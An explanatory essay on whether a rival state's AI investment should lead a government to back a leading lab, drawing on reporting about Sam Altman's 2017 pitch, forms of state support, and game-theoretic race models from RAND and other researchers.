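# Whether a Rival State's Investment in AI Should Prompt Government Support for a Leading Lab

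## The question, a first example and the terms

When one state invests heavily in artificial intelligence (AI), other states must decide whether to match it by investing too. Matching can include paying for research, building data centres, training engineers or buying AI systems for government ministries. A narrower proposal is to give public support to a leading lab, meaning a private company whose AI models are among the most capable in its country. In the United States, that would be a firm such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or its competitor Anthropic, and the rival state is usually China.

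People who favour such support argue that the lab already has the engineers and the machines, and that a state starting from nothing would lose years. Some opponents object to giving any public money to a private company, some would accept it only if the public owned what it paid for, and some think that both states would do better to hold back.

### The pitch of 2017

An early instance of the argument comes from OpenAI. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the trustworthiness of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Semafor summarised in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Kanchwala's account of the article, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026), Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI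 Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most or all of the mental work that people do, and the Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons.

When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things". He reportedly made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof that he never supplied. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a programme. One of them later told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

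Kanchwala suggests that Altman may have exaggerated the threat or invented it. The reported facts also fit a milder explanation, that he had heard rumours and believed them. A failed search does not prove that there was no such project, although intelligence agencies are better placed than most to find one of that size. Altman responded to the article in a blog post that he wrote after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary" and admitted to "many other mistakes", but the passages reprinted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* concern his beliefs about AI, his quarrel with Elon Musk and his dislike of conflict, and do not mention the 2017 meetings.

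The same investigation describes a plan inside OpenAI that took the argument further, which PC Gamer recounts in *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. After Page Hedley, a policy adviser, presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly proposed that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous" and says its staff at most discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting.

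### What the argument has to assume

A pitch of this kind sounds like one claim, that China is ahead or soon will be. It contains at least five:

1. The rival is investing in AI on a scale that matters.
2. The rival's investment endangers the state that hears the pitch.
3. Investing in return is the right reply.
4. The company making the pitch is the right recipient.
5. The reply does not create a worse danger than the one it answers.

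The argument depends on all five, and any one can be false while the other four are true. A rival may spend heavily on AI for factories and hospitals, which endangers nobody. If its spending is dangerous, stronger cyber defences, controls on chip exports or a treaty may still be a better response. If investment is the right response, the money may do more good at a chip maker, in the power grid or at a competing lab. Even a state that gets all of this right may hasten the arrival of systems that neither side can control.

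According to the reported account, the officials in 2017 tested only the claim about China, and the pitch failed on that claim alone. Even if they had found a Chinese programme, they would still have had no reason to choose OpenAI over another recipient, or to think that a second crash programme would make Americans safer. The absence of a secret Chinese project in 2017 also does not show what China has spent since.

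Altman's later statements drop some of these premises. The Decoder reported his view that any public money for AI infrastructure should support the whole industry and not one company, which gives up the claim about the right recipient. In New Delhi in June 2023, he argued for public funding without appealing to a rival. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea." His reason was that countries such as India could improve health care and other government services. Public money for AI can therefore be justified without a race, but that justification has to rest on the returns from the investment itself.

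Uncertainty about the premises compounds. Someone who gives each of the five an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give the whole chain about 33 percent (0.8⁵). That figure doesn't defeat the argument by itself, because governments often insure against unlikely disasters. But an argument from insurance has to show that the disaster would be very large and the cost of insuring against it small, and an official who accepts a weak claim about the rival needs stronger evidence about how dangerous the response would be.

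### What a government can give, and what it can get

Government support means any public help to a lab. The forms below run roughly from shallowest to deepest, where depth is how closely the state's fortunes become tied to the company's.

| Form | What the state gives | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Payment for a product or service | The product, and a customer's influence |
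| Computing power | Time on publicly funded chips | AI capacity at home, and grounds to ask for access or shares |
| Energy permits | Faster permission for power plants and grid connections | Data centres on its own soil, at little direct budget cost |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders if the company defaults | Construction that lenders might otherwise refuse or price higher |
| Grant | Money that the company need not repay | Agreed research or building work |
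| Minority share | Usually cash in exchange for stock | Part of any rise in value, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Full ownership | The purchase price, and all later losses | Control, and all later profits |

Purchase contracts are already routine. PC Gamer notes that OpenAI has signed a deal with the US Department of War. India is the clearest example of a government providing computing power. Its IndiaAI Mission supplies domestic developers with public funding and computing power, and *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the state may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

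The cost of a loan guarantee is easy to miss because the state pays nothing on the day it signs. If a lab borrows $10 billion for a data centre at 8 percent interest, a government guarantee removes almost all the lenders' risk. They may then accept 5 percent, which saves the lab $300 million a year. If the lab fails, taxpayers owe the lenders up to $10 billion, and if it prospers, they get nothing beyond whatever fee or share was negotiated at the start. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that she wanted the government to "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans in this way. According to The Decoder, Altman's position was that OpenAI had not asked for direct guarantees, apart from its part in federal efforts to expand American chip manufacturing. Guarantees would appeal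 to OpenAI because it planned at the time to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annual revenue of roughly $20 billion.

Intel is the American model for minority shares. Under a 2025 agreement, the government invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker for about 9.9 percent of its common stock and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June 2026, President Trump raised the possibility of stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). When TIME later asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview, he answered, "I might."

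Altman's own share proposal is the reverse of a subsidy. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to the public. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, list six companies in the plan, value the combined stake at about $800 billion, and add that Senator Bernie Sanders would take 50 percent. The state would pay no cash for the shares, so the plan counts as government support only if the companies receive something else in return. Kalash thinks they would, because a small public stake could give them political protection and cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

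He also warns that a government that owns part of a lab may become reluctant to investigate it, and that it cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless those roles are firmly separated. He proposes a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, open tenders for public contracts, and no promise of rescue. In return for computing power, energy or contracts, the state could ask for more than shares: cheap computing time for universities and start-ups, safety testing, or copies of essential model infrastructure held in escrow in case the company fails.

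Kalash then argues that nationalisation has in this sense already begun, since it starts with stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts. That is a very broad use of the word. A government that is only a customer can leave when the contract ends, whereas an owner carries the losses, and much of the dispute over support concerns that difference. Kalash himself still thinks full state ownership of a frontier lab is unlikely in most democracies.

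Depth is also separate from favouritism. A national champion is a company that a government favours over its domestic competitors so that it can compete abroad. A loan guarantee available only to the leading lab makes it a national champion, but winning an open tender for AI services does not.

### Best replies and equilibria

The claim that investing is the right reply is a claim in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player from worst to best. In this example, two states, A and B, can each race, by investing as fast as possible, or show restraint. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

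| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is the choice that serves A best, given what B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing, so racing is A's best reply. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so racing is again A's best reply. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other player might do. Racing is dominant for A, and also for B because the table is symmetrical.

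A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The game in this table is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both states to race, which gives each 2. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each 3, but either could then gain by racing.

If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a hasty winner might lose control of what it has built, the best reply to restraint becomes restraint (3 against 2.5). The best reply to racing is still to race. The game is now a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. Formal models of AI races show what raises or lowers these payoffs.

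The difference matters for the 2017 pitch. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race whatever B does, so intelligence about a Chinese programme would not change the American choice, whereas in the coordination game it would decide that choice. Someone who presents news of the rival's project as the reason to invest is therefore assuming something closer to the coordination game, in which a false report can push two states into a race when both would otherwise have held back.

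The table covers only part of the argument. The rival's conduct determines the column, and the danger it poses is the fall in A's payoff from 3 to 1. The payoffs for racing have to include the risk that racing itself creates, or racing will look more attractive than it is. The table also leaves out companies, so even if national investment is a dominant strategy, the table doesn't show which firm, if any, should receive the money.

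A company could also create such a game. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when its staff discussed the bidding war and later became head of policy at Anthropic, described the plan as "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", according to PC Gamer. A state that declined to pay would face rivals that had paid, and the company would have created that danger by being willing to sell to all of them. If every state paid, none would gain on the others, and the company would collect from each.

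### Races between states and races between companies

The phrase "the AI race" is used for two contests. States compete for security and influence, and companies compete for customers, investors and staff. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes the second contest in April 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's stood at $24 billion. OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora to concentrate on coding tools that it could sell to businesses. China is not part of the article's explanation. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, suggests that the same commercial competition puts pressure on safety. Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model able to find weaknesses in every major operating system, and shared it with firms that could repair them. Wright worries that the next company may not wait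 to release such a model, because a release could bring in a great deal of money and upstage a bitter rival.

A lab can fall behind a domestic competitor without any loss to its country. Suppose OpenAI trails Anthropic by six months and both lead every Chinese lab. That is a serious problem for OpenAI but not for the United States. A subsidy to OpenAI might change the ranking of American labs without changing the country's position relative to China. It could even slow Anthropic, the leading lab, if OpenAI used the money to outbid it for chips and engineers. The national case for support must depend on how much the money adds to the country's capability, and a company's fear of its domestic rivals is not evidence that it would add any.

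The two contests also differ in who can stop them. A government can bind all the companies on its territory with one law, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor by complying. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, so restraint between them depends on agreement and on each side's ability to check the other.

Each contest nonetheless affects the other. In 2026, when asked about controls on AI companies, Trump said he did not want restrictions that would leave the country second to China, adding, "Whoever wins with AI is going to win", according to Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. In Washington the same day, Altman spoke of a need to "pace" development as models grow more capable. By September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive had both backed proposals for deliberate pacing, and CoinGape reports that Trump rejected them, citing China.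 A law could have slowed all the American labs together, but Trump judged the idea by its effect on the race between states.

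## When a rival's investment makes investment the best reply

States that arm because they feel unsafe tend to make their neighbours feel unsafe too, even when nobody wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of it. In one of its examples, Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, Britain concluded that it was directed against Britain. Jervis agrees that it was, but thinks the British overlooked how exposed their own navy had left Germany.

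Jervis also quotes a British army memo of 1903 that anticipates the modern case for matching. Britain had to decide whether to build a railway from India to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, because Russia might build one from its side. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. The memo favoured building. Jervis points out that it omitted a fourth case, in which neither side builds, and that this strongly biased the analysis. An official who compares "we both invest in AI" only with "they invest and we don't" omits the same case.

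Even a state that expects its rival to arm does not always have to match it. Jervis traces the dilemma mainly to what a state loses if it holds back while the other side does not. A state that could survive a broken bargain can wait for clear evidence before responding. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The debate about AI involves the same disagreement. A state that trails by six months has time to respond if its rival can only use the lead to sell better software, but not if six months is long enough for the rival to disable its defences.

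The cost of defending against the rival's weapons also matters. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence, and the rival can then restore its position with 25 cents. If each reply continues to be half the size of the last, the race dies out. If each side must instead spend $1.20 to offset a dollar of the other's spending, the replies grow. Jervis adds that states can escape much of the dilemma when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because the same data centre can train a model that repairs software and a model that breaks into it.

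Jervis thinks states can give a rival too much benefit of the doubt as well as too little. Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma assume that only an aggressor could object to their weapons, so they take the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions. But leaders who are too alert to the dilemma can mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as he thinks the British did with Hitler.

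### The RAND model

Jervis ranked the possible outcomes but did not say how far apart they were. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report published by the American research organisation RAND, gives them numerical values. It models two identical states that choose once, at the same time, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and developing it faster with less attention to risk. These choices correspond to restraint and racing, though restraint here does not mean a halt. In the model, exactly one of the states develops AGI whatever they choose.

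The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of AGI to the state that develops it first.
- *B* is its value to the other state, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a restrained state gets there first although the other races. It is below one half.
- *c* is a cost that falls on both states if either of them races. It covers loss of control over the AI, its misuse to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

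The difference between *A* and *B* is the first-mover advantage. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first.

RAND does not estimate these quantities, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, a state that races against a restrained rival has a 70 percent chance of getting 100 and a 30 percent chance of getting 20. Its expected value is 76 before the shared cost, and the restrained state's is 44 before the same cost.

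| The state's choice and its rival's | Payoff to the state | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival shows restraint | 76 − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| It shows restraint, the rival races | 44 − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Both race | 60 − *c* | 50 | 35 |

Against a restrained rival, racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so racing brings an expected gain of 16 before its cost. In general, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and the cost is *c*. When *c* is 10, the gain exceeds the cost, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 50, although both would have got 60 under mutual restraint. When *c* is 25, racing against a restrained rival yields 51, less than the 60 from restraint. The game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint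 is stable once reached.

If the rival races, racing is the better reply in both cases. It beats restraint by 50 to 34 when *c* is 10, and by 35 to 19 when *c* is 25. The margin is 16 each time and would be 16 even if *c* were 1,000, because the rival's racing already imposes the shared cost on both states. Restraint would not avoid that cost and would only lower the state's chance of being first. In this model, a state that knows its rival is racing should therefore race, however dangerous it thinks racing is.

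This conclusion assumes that one racer does as much damage as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. If a second racer makes disaster more likely, the result can reverse. Suppose that *c* is 25 when one state races and 45 when both do. If its rival races, a state then gets 15 by racing and 19 by holding back, so it should hold back.

### When the states choose again and again

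Governments revise their AI policies every year, so the second version of the RAND model has the states choose in repeated rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that nobody develops AGI. In that case, both states collect an interim return from the AI they have and choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the payoffs in the table apply.

Suppose first that each state picks one policy and keeps it until the end. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

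(1 − *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *p* × (interim return from mutual restraint − interim return from racing alone).

With *c* at 10, the square bracket equals 6. If *p* is 0.9, restraint has to earn about 0.67 more per round than racing alone would. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn 6 more. A long wait for AGI therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that restraint earns more in the meantime. But AI companies sell each new generation of models, so the faster developer could easily have the higher interim return, and a long wait would then make restraint harder to sustain. Even with *c* at 25 and *p* at 0.9, which looks safer, restraint survives only if racing earns no more than 1 extra per round.

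States can do better if they react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both hold back until one races, after which both race permanently. In the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 10, if *p* is 0.9 and interim returns are the same whatever either state does, a state that cheats for one round has a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives while it is ahead. Its advantage of 16 is therefore worth only 1.6 in expectation, while the permanent race that follows lowers its payoff by 10. Both states therefore hold back, although the same payoffs would lead them to race if they chose only once.

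The threat works only if the other side notices the cheating. With these numbers, a state that can hide its racing for nine rounds still ends up worse off (it gains 9.8 and loses 10), but one that can hide it for ten comes out slightly ahead. The number of rounds also has to be open-ended. If both states know which round is the last, both race in it because neither can be punished afterward. The threat then can't deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

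Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), is less hopeful that repeated play leads to cooperation. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play strengthens the competitive incentives, as does adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation may appear only once the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Whether two governments hold back therefore depends on what each can gain before the other reacts, not just on whether they will deal with each other for years.

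### What news of the rival's programme changes

News that a rival is racing, like the 2017 pitch, can change a state's best reply only in a coordination game. The RAND model gives a rough idea of how convincing such news has to be. When *c* is 25, restraint is worth 9 more than racing if the rival is restrained, and 16 less if the rival races. The state should therefore race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 36 percent (9 divided by 25). A rumour that raises an official's estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent should not change the policy, but one that raises it to 40 percent should. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is (*c* − 16)/*c*, so it rises to 84 percent when *c* is 100. The more dangerous a race would be, the better the evidence a state needs before joining one. Altman's "I've heard things" was poor evidence, and people who think racing is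 very dangerous had the least reason to act on it.

A rival's investment also doesn't necessarily show that it is racing. In the RAND model, a state races by giving less attention to risk, which can't be seen in a budget figure. A rival could double its spending and put much of the money into safety research.

News can also change the game itself. Suppose intelligence about new computing clusters shows that a sprint is more decisive than anyone had thought, so that a state that holds back has a 10 percent chance of being first instead of 30. The extra speed is then worth 32, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma even with *c* at 25. News can also have the opposite effect. If the state that comes second can copy most of what the first has built, *B* might be 60 instead of 20. Speed is then worth only 8, and the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 10 becomes a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues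 mention a possible second-mover advantage but leave it out of their equations, and they assume that both states see the risks in the same way. If instead one state puts *c* at 25 and its rival puts it at 10, the rival races regardless, and the more worried state's best reply is to race as well.

Much of the public argument is about which of the two games the AI race is. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call it a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. On the other side, the commentator Hunter Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that to people who fear AGI, building it and using it are the same act. In his view, a state that held back from building AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint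 makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster well above 50 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, answers Ash with a simple calculation. It assigns a value of 0 to doing nothing, *W* to winning with a controlled AI, and −*D* to losing control. A state that races alone gains on average if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if *D* equals *W*, and 10 percent if *D* is nine times *W*. Above the threshold, the game is a coordination game.

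The title is too strong, because the algebra shows that the race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold. A commenter on the post adds that individual leaders may put a very high value on winning, because superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all mental work) might let them live much longer. A higher *W* raises the threshold. In this model, as in RAND's, a second builder adds no risk, so racing remains the best reply to a rival that is certain to race.

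### When the winner's caution counts

In the RAND model, a reckless state imposes the cost *c* even if its careful rival gets to AGI first. It seems at least as natural to assume that the danger comes from the system that arrives first, and that a careful winner's system is safe. If *A* stays at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, but *c* falls on the two states only when the winner raced, restraint against a racing rival is worth 44 − 0.7*c*, because there is a 30 percent chance that the careful state wins and neither state bears *c*. Racing against a racing rival is still worth 60 − *c*. Once *c* is above about 53, the state should hold back even if it knows that its rival won't.

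*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this kind for superintelligence. It is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Readers can check the algebra for themselves.

A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if it loses to a safe winner, and −*C* if the winner loses control. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the winner takes everything and a state that loses to a safe winner receives 0. A winner that showed restraint always keeps control, but one that raced keeps it with probability *s*, which the paper sets at 0.85, leaving a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

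Racing also makes a state faster, and how much this improves its odds of winning depends on *σ*, which the paper calls technological uncertainty. Racing against a restrained rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*k*, where *k* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. For two equally capable states, that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent when *σ* is 0.2, and to 82 percent when *σ* is 0.1. The name is slightly misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as partly a doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins. A higher *σ* means that luck matters more in the race, so a head start or cutting corners guarantees less.

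Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Let *L* be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Restraint is the best reply to a restrained rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^−*k*) × *L* − 1,

and it is the best reply to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*k* − 1) × *L* − 1.

Both formulas compare the benefit of speed with the harm from recklessness. A bigger prize (*W*) raises the thresholds. A higher chance of losing (*L*) also raises them, because a state that would probably lose a fair race has more to gain from cutting corners. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds are as follows.

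| | Restraint is the best reply to restraint if *C* is above | Restraint is the best reply to racing if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *σ* = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

A value of 2.16 means that the drop from a safe defeat to losing control is a little over twice the drop from a safe victory to a safe defeat. People who think that losing control could mean human extinction will put the value well above 2.16, and may put it well above 8.86. Others, who expect an AI accident to be harmful but recoverable, may put it below 0.76.

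The payoffs behind the first row show how the best reply changes. When *C* is 1, a state facing a restrained rival gets 0.50 from restraint and 0.48 from racing, so it holds back. Facing a racing rival, it gets 0.22 from restraint and 0.28 from racing, so it races. When *C* is 3, a state facing a racing rival gets about 0.02 from restraint and −0.03 from racing, so restraint is better, though both payoffs are poor. This case doesn't occur in the RAND model because a careful state there can never make the outcome safer once its rival has begun to race.

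Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race, and that is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. This is the coordination game.
- In Safe Harmony, both states show restraint, and that is the only stable outcome.
- In Subversion, the state that is ahead shows restraint and the state that is behind races.

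When *σ* is 0.2, two equally capable states are in Preemption if *C* is below 0.76, in Trust if it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead. Suppose that *σ* is 0.1 and that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice (a capability gap of 0.2 in the paper's units). The leader then does better to hold back against a racing rival once *C* passes 1.35, while the laggard keeps racing against a restrained leader until *C* reaches 3.56. So when *C* is 2, the laggard races and the leader's best reply is still to hold back. Holding back cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it removes the 15 percent risk from every race the leader wins, which is worth more to the leader at these values.

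This matters because calls to match a rival's investment usually come from the country that thinks it is ahead. In the Subversion case, a Chinese sprint does not automatically give the United States a reason to sprint if it has a comfortable lead. When the two countries are level, the temptation to cut corners is strongest, and the model supports racing much more strongly.

Much depends on inputs that nobody can measure. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues concede that such surveys are very uncertain. If racing instead carries a 5 percent risk, and so also gains less speed, the thresholds for equal states with *σ* at 0.2 become 1.21 and 1.70. The range between them, where a state should do whatever its rival does, shrinks to about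 a third of its former width.

The paper uses the word "moratorium" and describes restraint as a temporary halt, but in its equations two restrained states still finish the race, and one of them wins safely. The results therefore support careful development more directly than they support a ban under which nobody builds anything.

Finally, a government's decision depends on how much harm its leaders expect. The paper argues that leaders' estimates are rising and cites the expert statements of 2023, the British summit on AI safety that year and the safety institutes that followed. Trump's rejection of deliberate pacing in September 2026 suggests that at least one of the two governments that matter most has not reached the same conclusion.

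### How much to spend

So far each state has had two choices, but governments decide on amounts. Economists study this with contest models, in which each player's chance of winning a prize depends on how much it spends compared with the other. In the simplest version, a state that spends *z* against a rival that spends *y* wins with probability *z*/(*z* + *y*), and both lose what they have spent. If the prize is worth 100, the state's expected payoff is 100*z*/(*z* + *y*) − *z*. Setting the derivative with respect to *z* to zero gives the best reply:

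*z* = √(100*y*) − *y*.

| Rival spends | Best reply | Payoff from the best reply | Payoff from spending the same as the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 46 |
| 9 | 21 | 49 | 41 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 | −14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The state's best reply rises with the rival's spending until the rival spends 25, then falls. When the rival spends little, a small increase threatens a prize the state was likely to win, so the state should pay more to protect it. When the rival spends heavily, each further unit the state spends adds so little to its chance of winning that it does better to spend less. A state that learns its rival has raised its budget therefore can't tell whether to raise or cut its own unless it also knows how large the rival's budget already is relative to the prize.

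Matching the rival's spending is the best reply only when the rival spends 25. Both states spending 25 is also the equilibrium, and it is wasteful because each spends a quarter of the prize's value for the same even chance of winning it would have had if both had spent 1.

In general, the turning point comes when the rival's spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value, which gives advocates of matching a fair argument. If being first to AGI is worth many trillions of dollars, probably no state is spending close to a quarter of that, so the rising part of the curve applies and more Chinese investment would call for more American investment. But the prize is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the estimates often come from people seeking the funding. The simple contest also has no equivalent of *c*. Because it leaves out the danger of the race, its best reply tends to involve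 more spending than in a model where haste can end in disaster.

### Who does the building

All these models treat the state as if it built the AI itself. Abraham and colleagues say openly that they leave out what individual firms do and assume that countries set the priorities and companies follow. Roussel and colleagues note that a real government is many people with their own aims, and that a party facing an election every four years may prefer a quick success to the country's long-term interest. Neither model includes a lab whose aims could differ from its government's.

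A lab's incentives could easily differ from the state's. In the RAND example with *c* at 25, the state should show restraint if its rival does. If a private lab enjoyed the full advantage of being first but bore only a tenth of the shared cost, its *c* would be 2.5 while speed would still be worth 16, so racing would be its best choice whatever anyone else did. A government that pays such a lab and lets it set its own pace could end up in a race that the government had good reason to avoid.

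A rival's investment can also give a state a reason to race without giving it a reason to spend public money. In the RAND model and in Roussel's, a state speeds up by taking less care, which requires no public money. In the contest model, spending does improve a state's chances, but private money works as well as public money. If the rival spends 9, the best reply is 21, so if private investors at home are already spending 21, the government's best contribution is zero. Trade economics deals with whether a foreign subsidy changes that calculation. Evidence is needed to tell whether public money adds anything to what investors would have spent anyway.

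Even if the state should race and private spending is too low, the payoffs in the models don't depend on who receives the state's support, so the models are no reason to choose the leading lab.

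## The case for government backing of the leading lab

People who want the government to back the leading labs need reasons beyond the size of a rival's budget. Leopold Aschenbrenner has given the fullest set in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays he published two months after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In one essay, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a prediction, but he also argues that it is the only sane option. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the future he described.

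### Stakes that investors do not pay for

Aschenbrenner's argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* starts with military power. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. The ground war took 100 hours. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader might even be able to find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons.

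If that is right, private investors will undervalue the technology, because they pay for what a lab can sell and earn nothing extra if its models deter a war. Aschenbrenner is more concerned with who controls the technology than with funding, though. He thinks no chief executive should control superintelligence, for the same reason that none should control the nuclear arsenal. Governments have courts, laws and military traditions that have restrained armed force for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

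He expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares the labs' relationship with the government to that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon, and thinks literal nationalisation is possible but unnecessary. His argument supports backing several labs at first and a single project later. It doesn't justify giving public money to a lab that keeps its own board and launch dates, because the chief executive would still be in command.

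In November 2024 a bipartisan body that advises Congress turned a similar idea into an official recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urges Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission asked for two specific measures:

- The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them.
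- The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in federal contracting, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

A long contract helps a company borrow because lenders can see future revenue, and the rating would require suppliers to fill its orders for scarce parts first. Both measures are for leading companies rather than a single one, and the Commission did not name a preferred lab or an amount of money.

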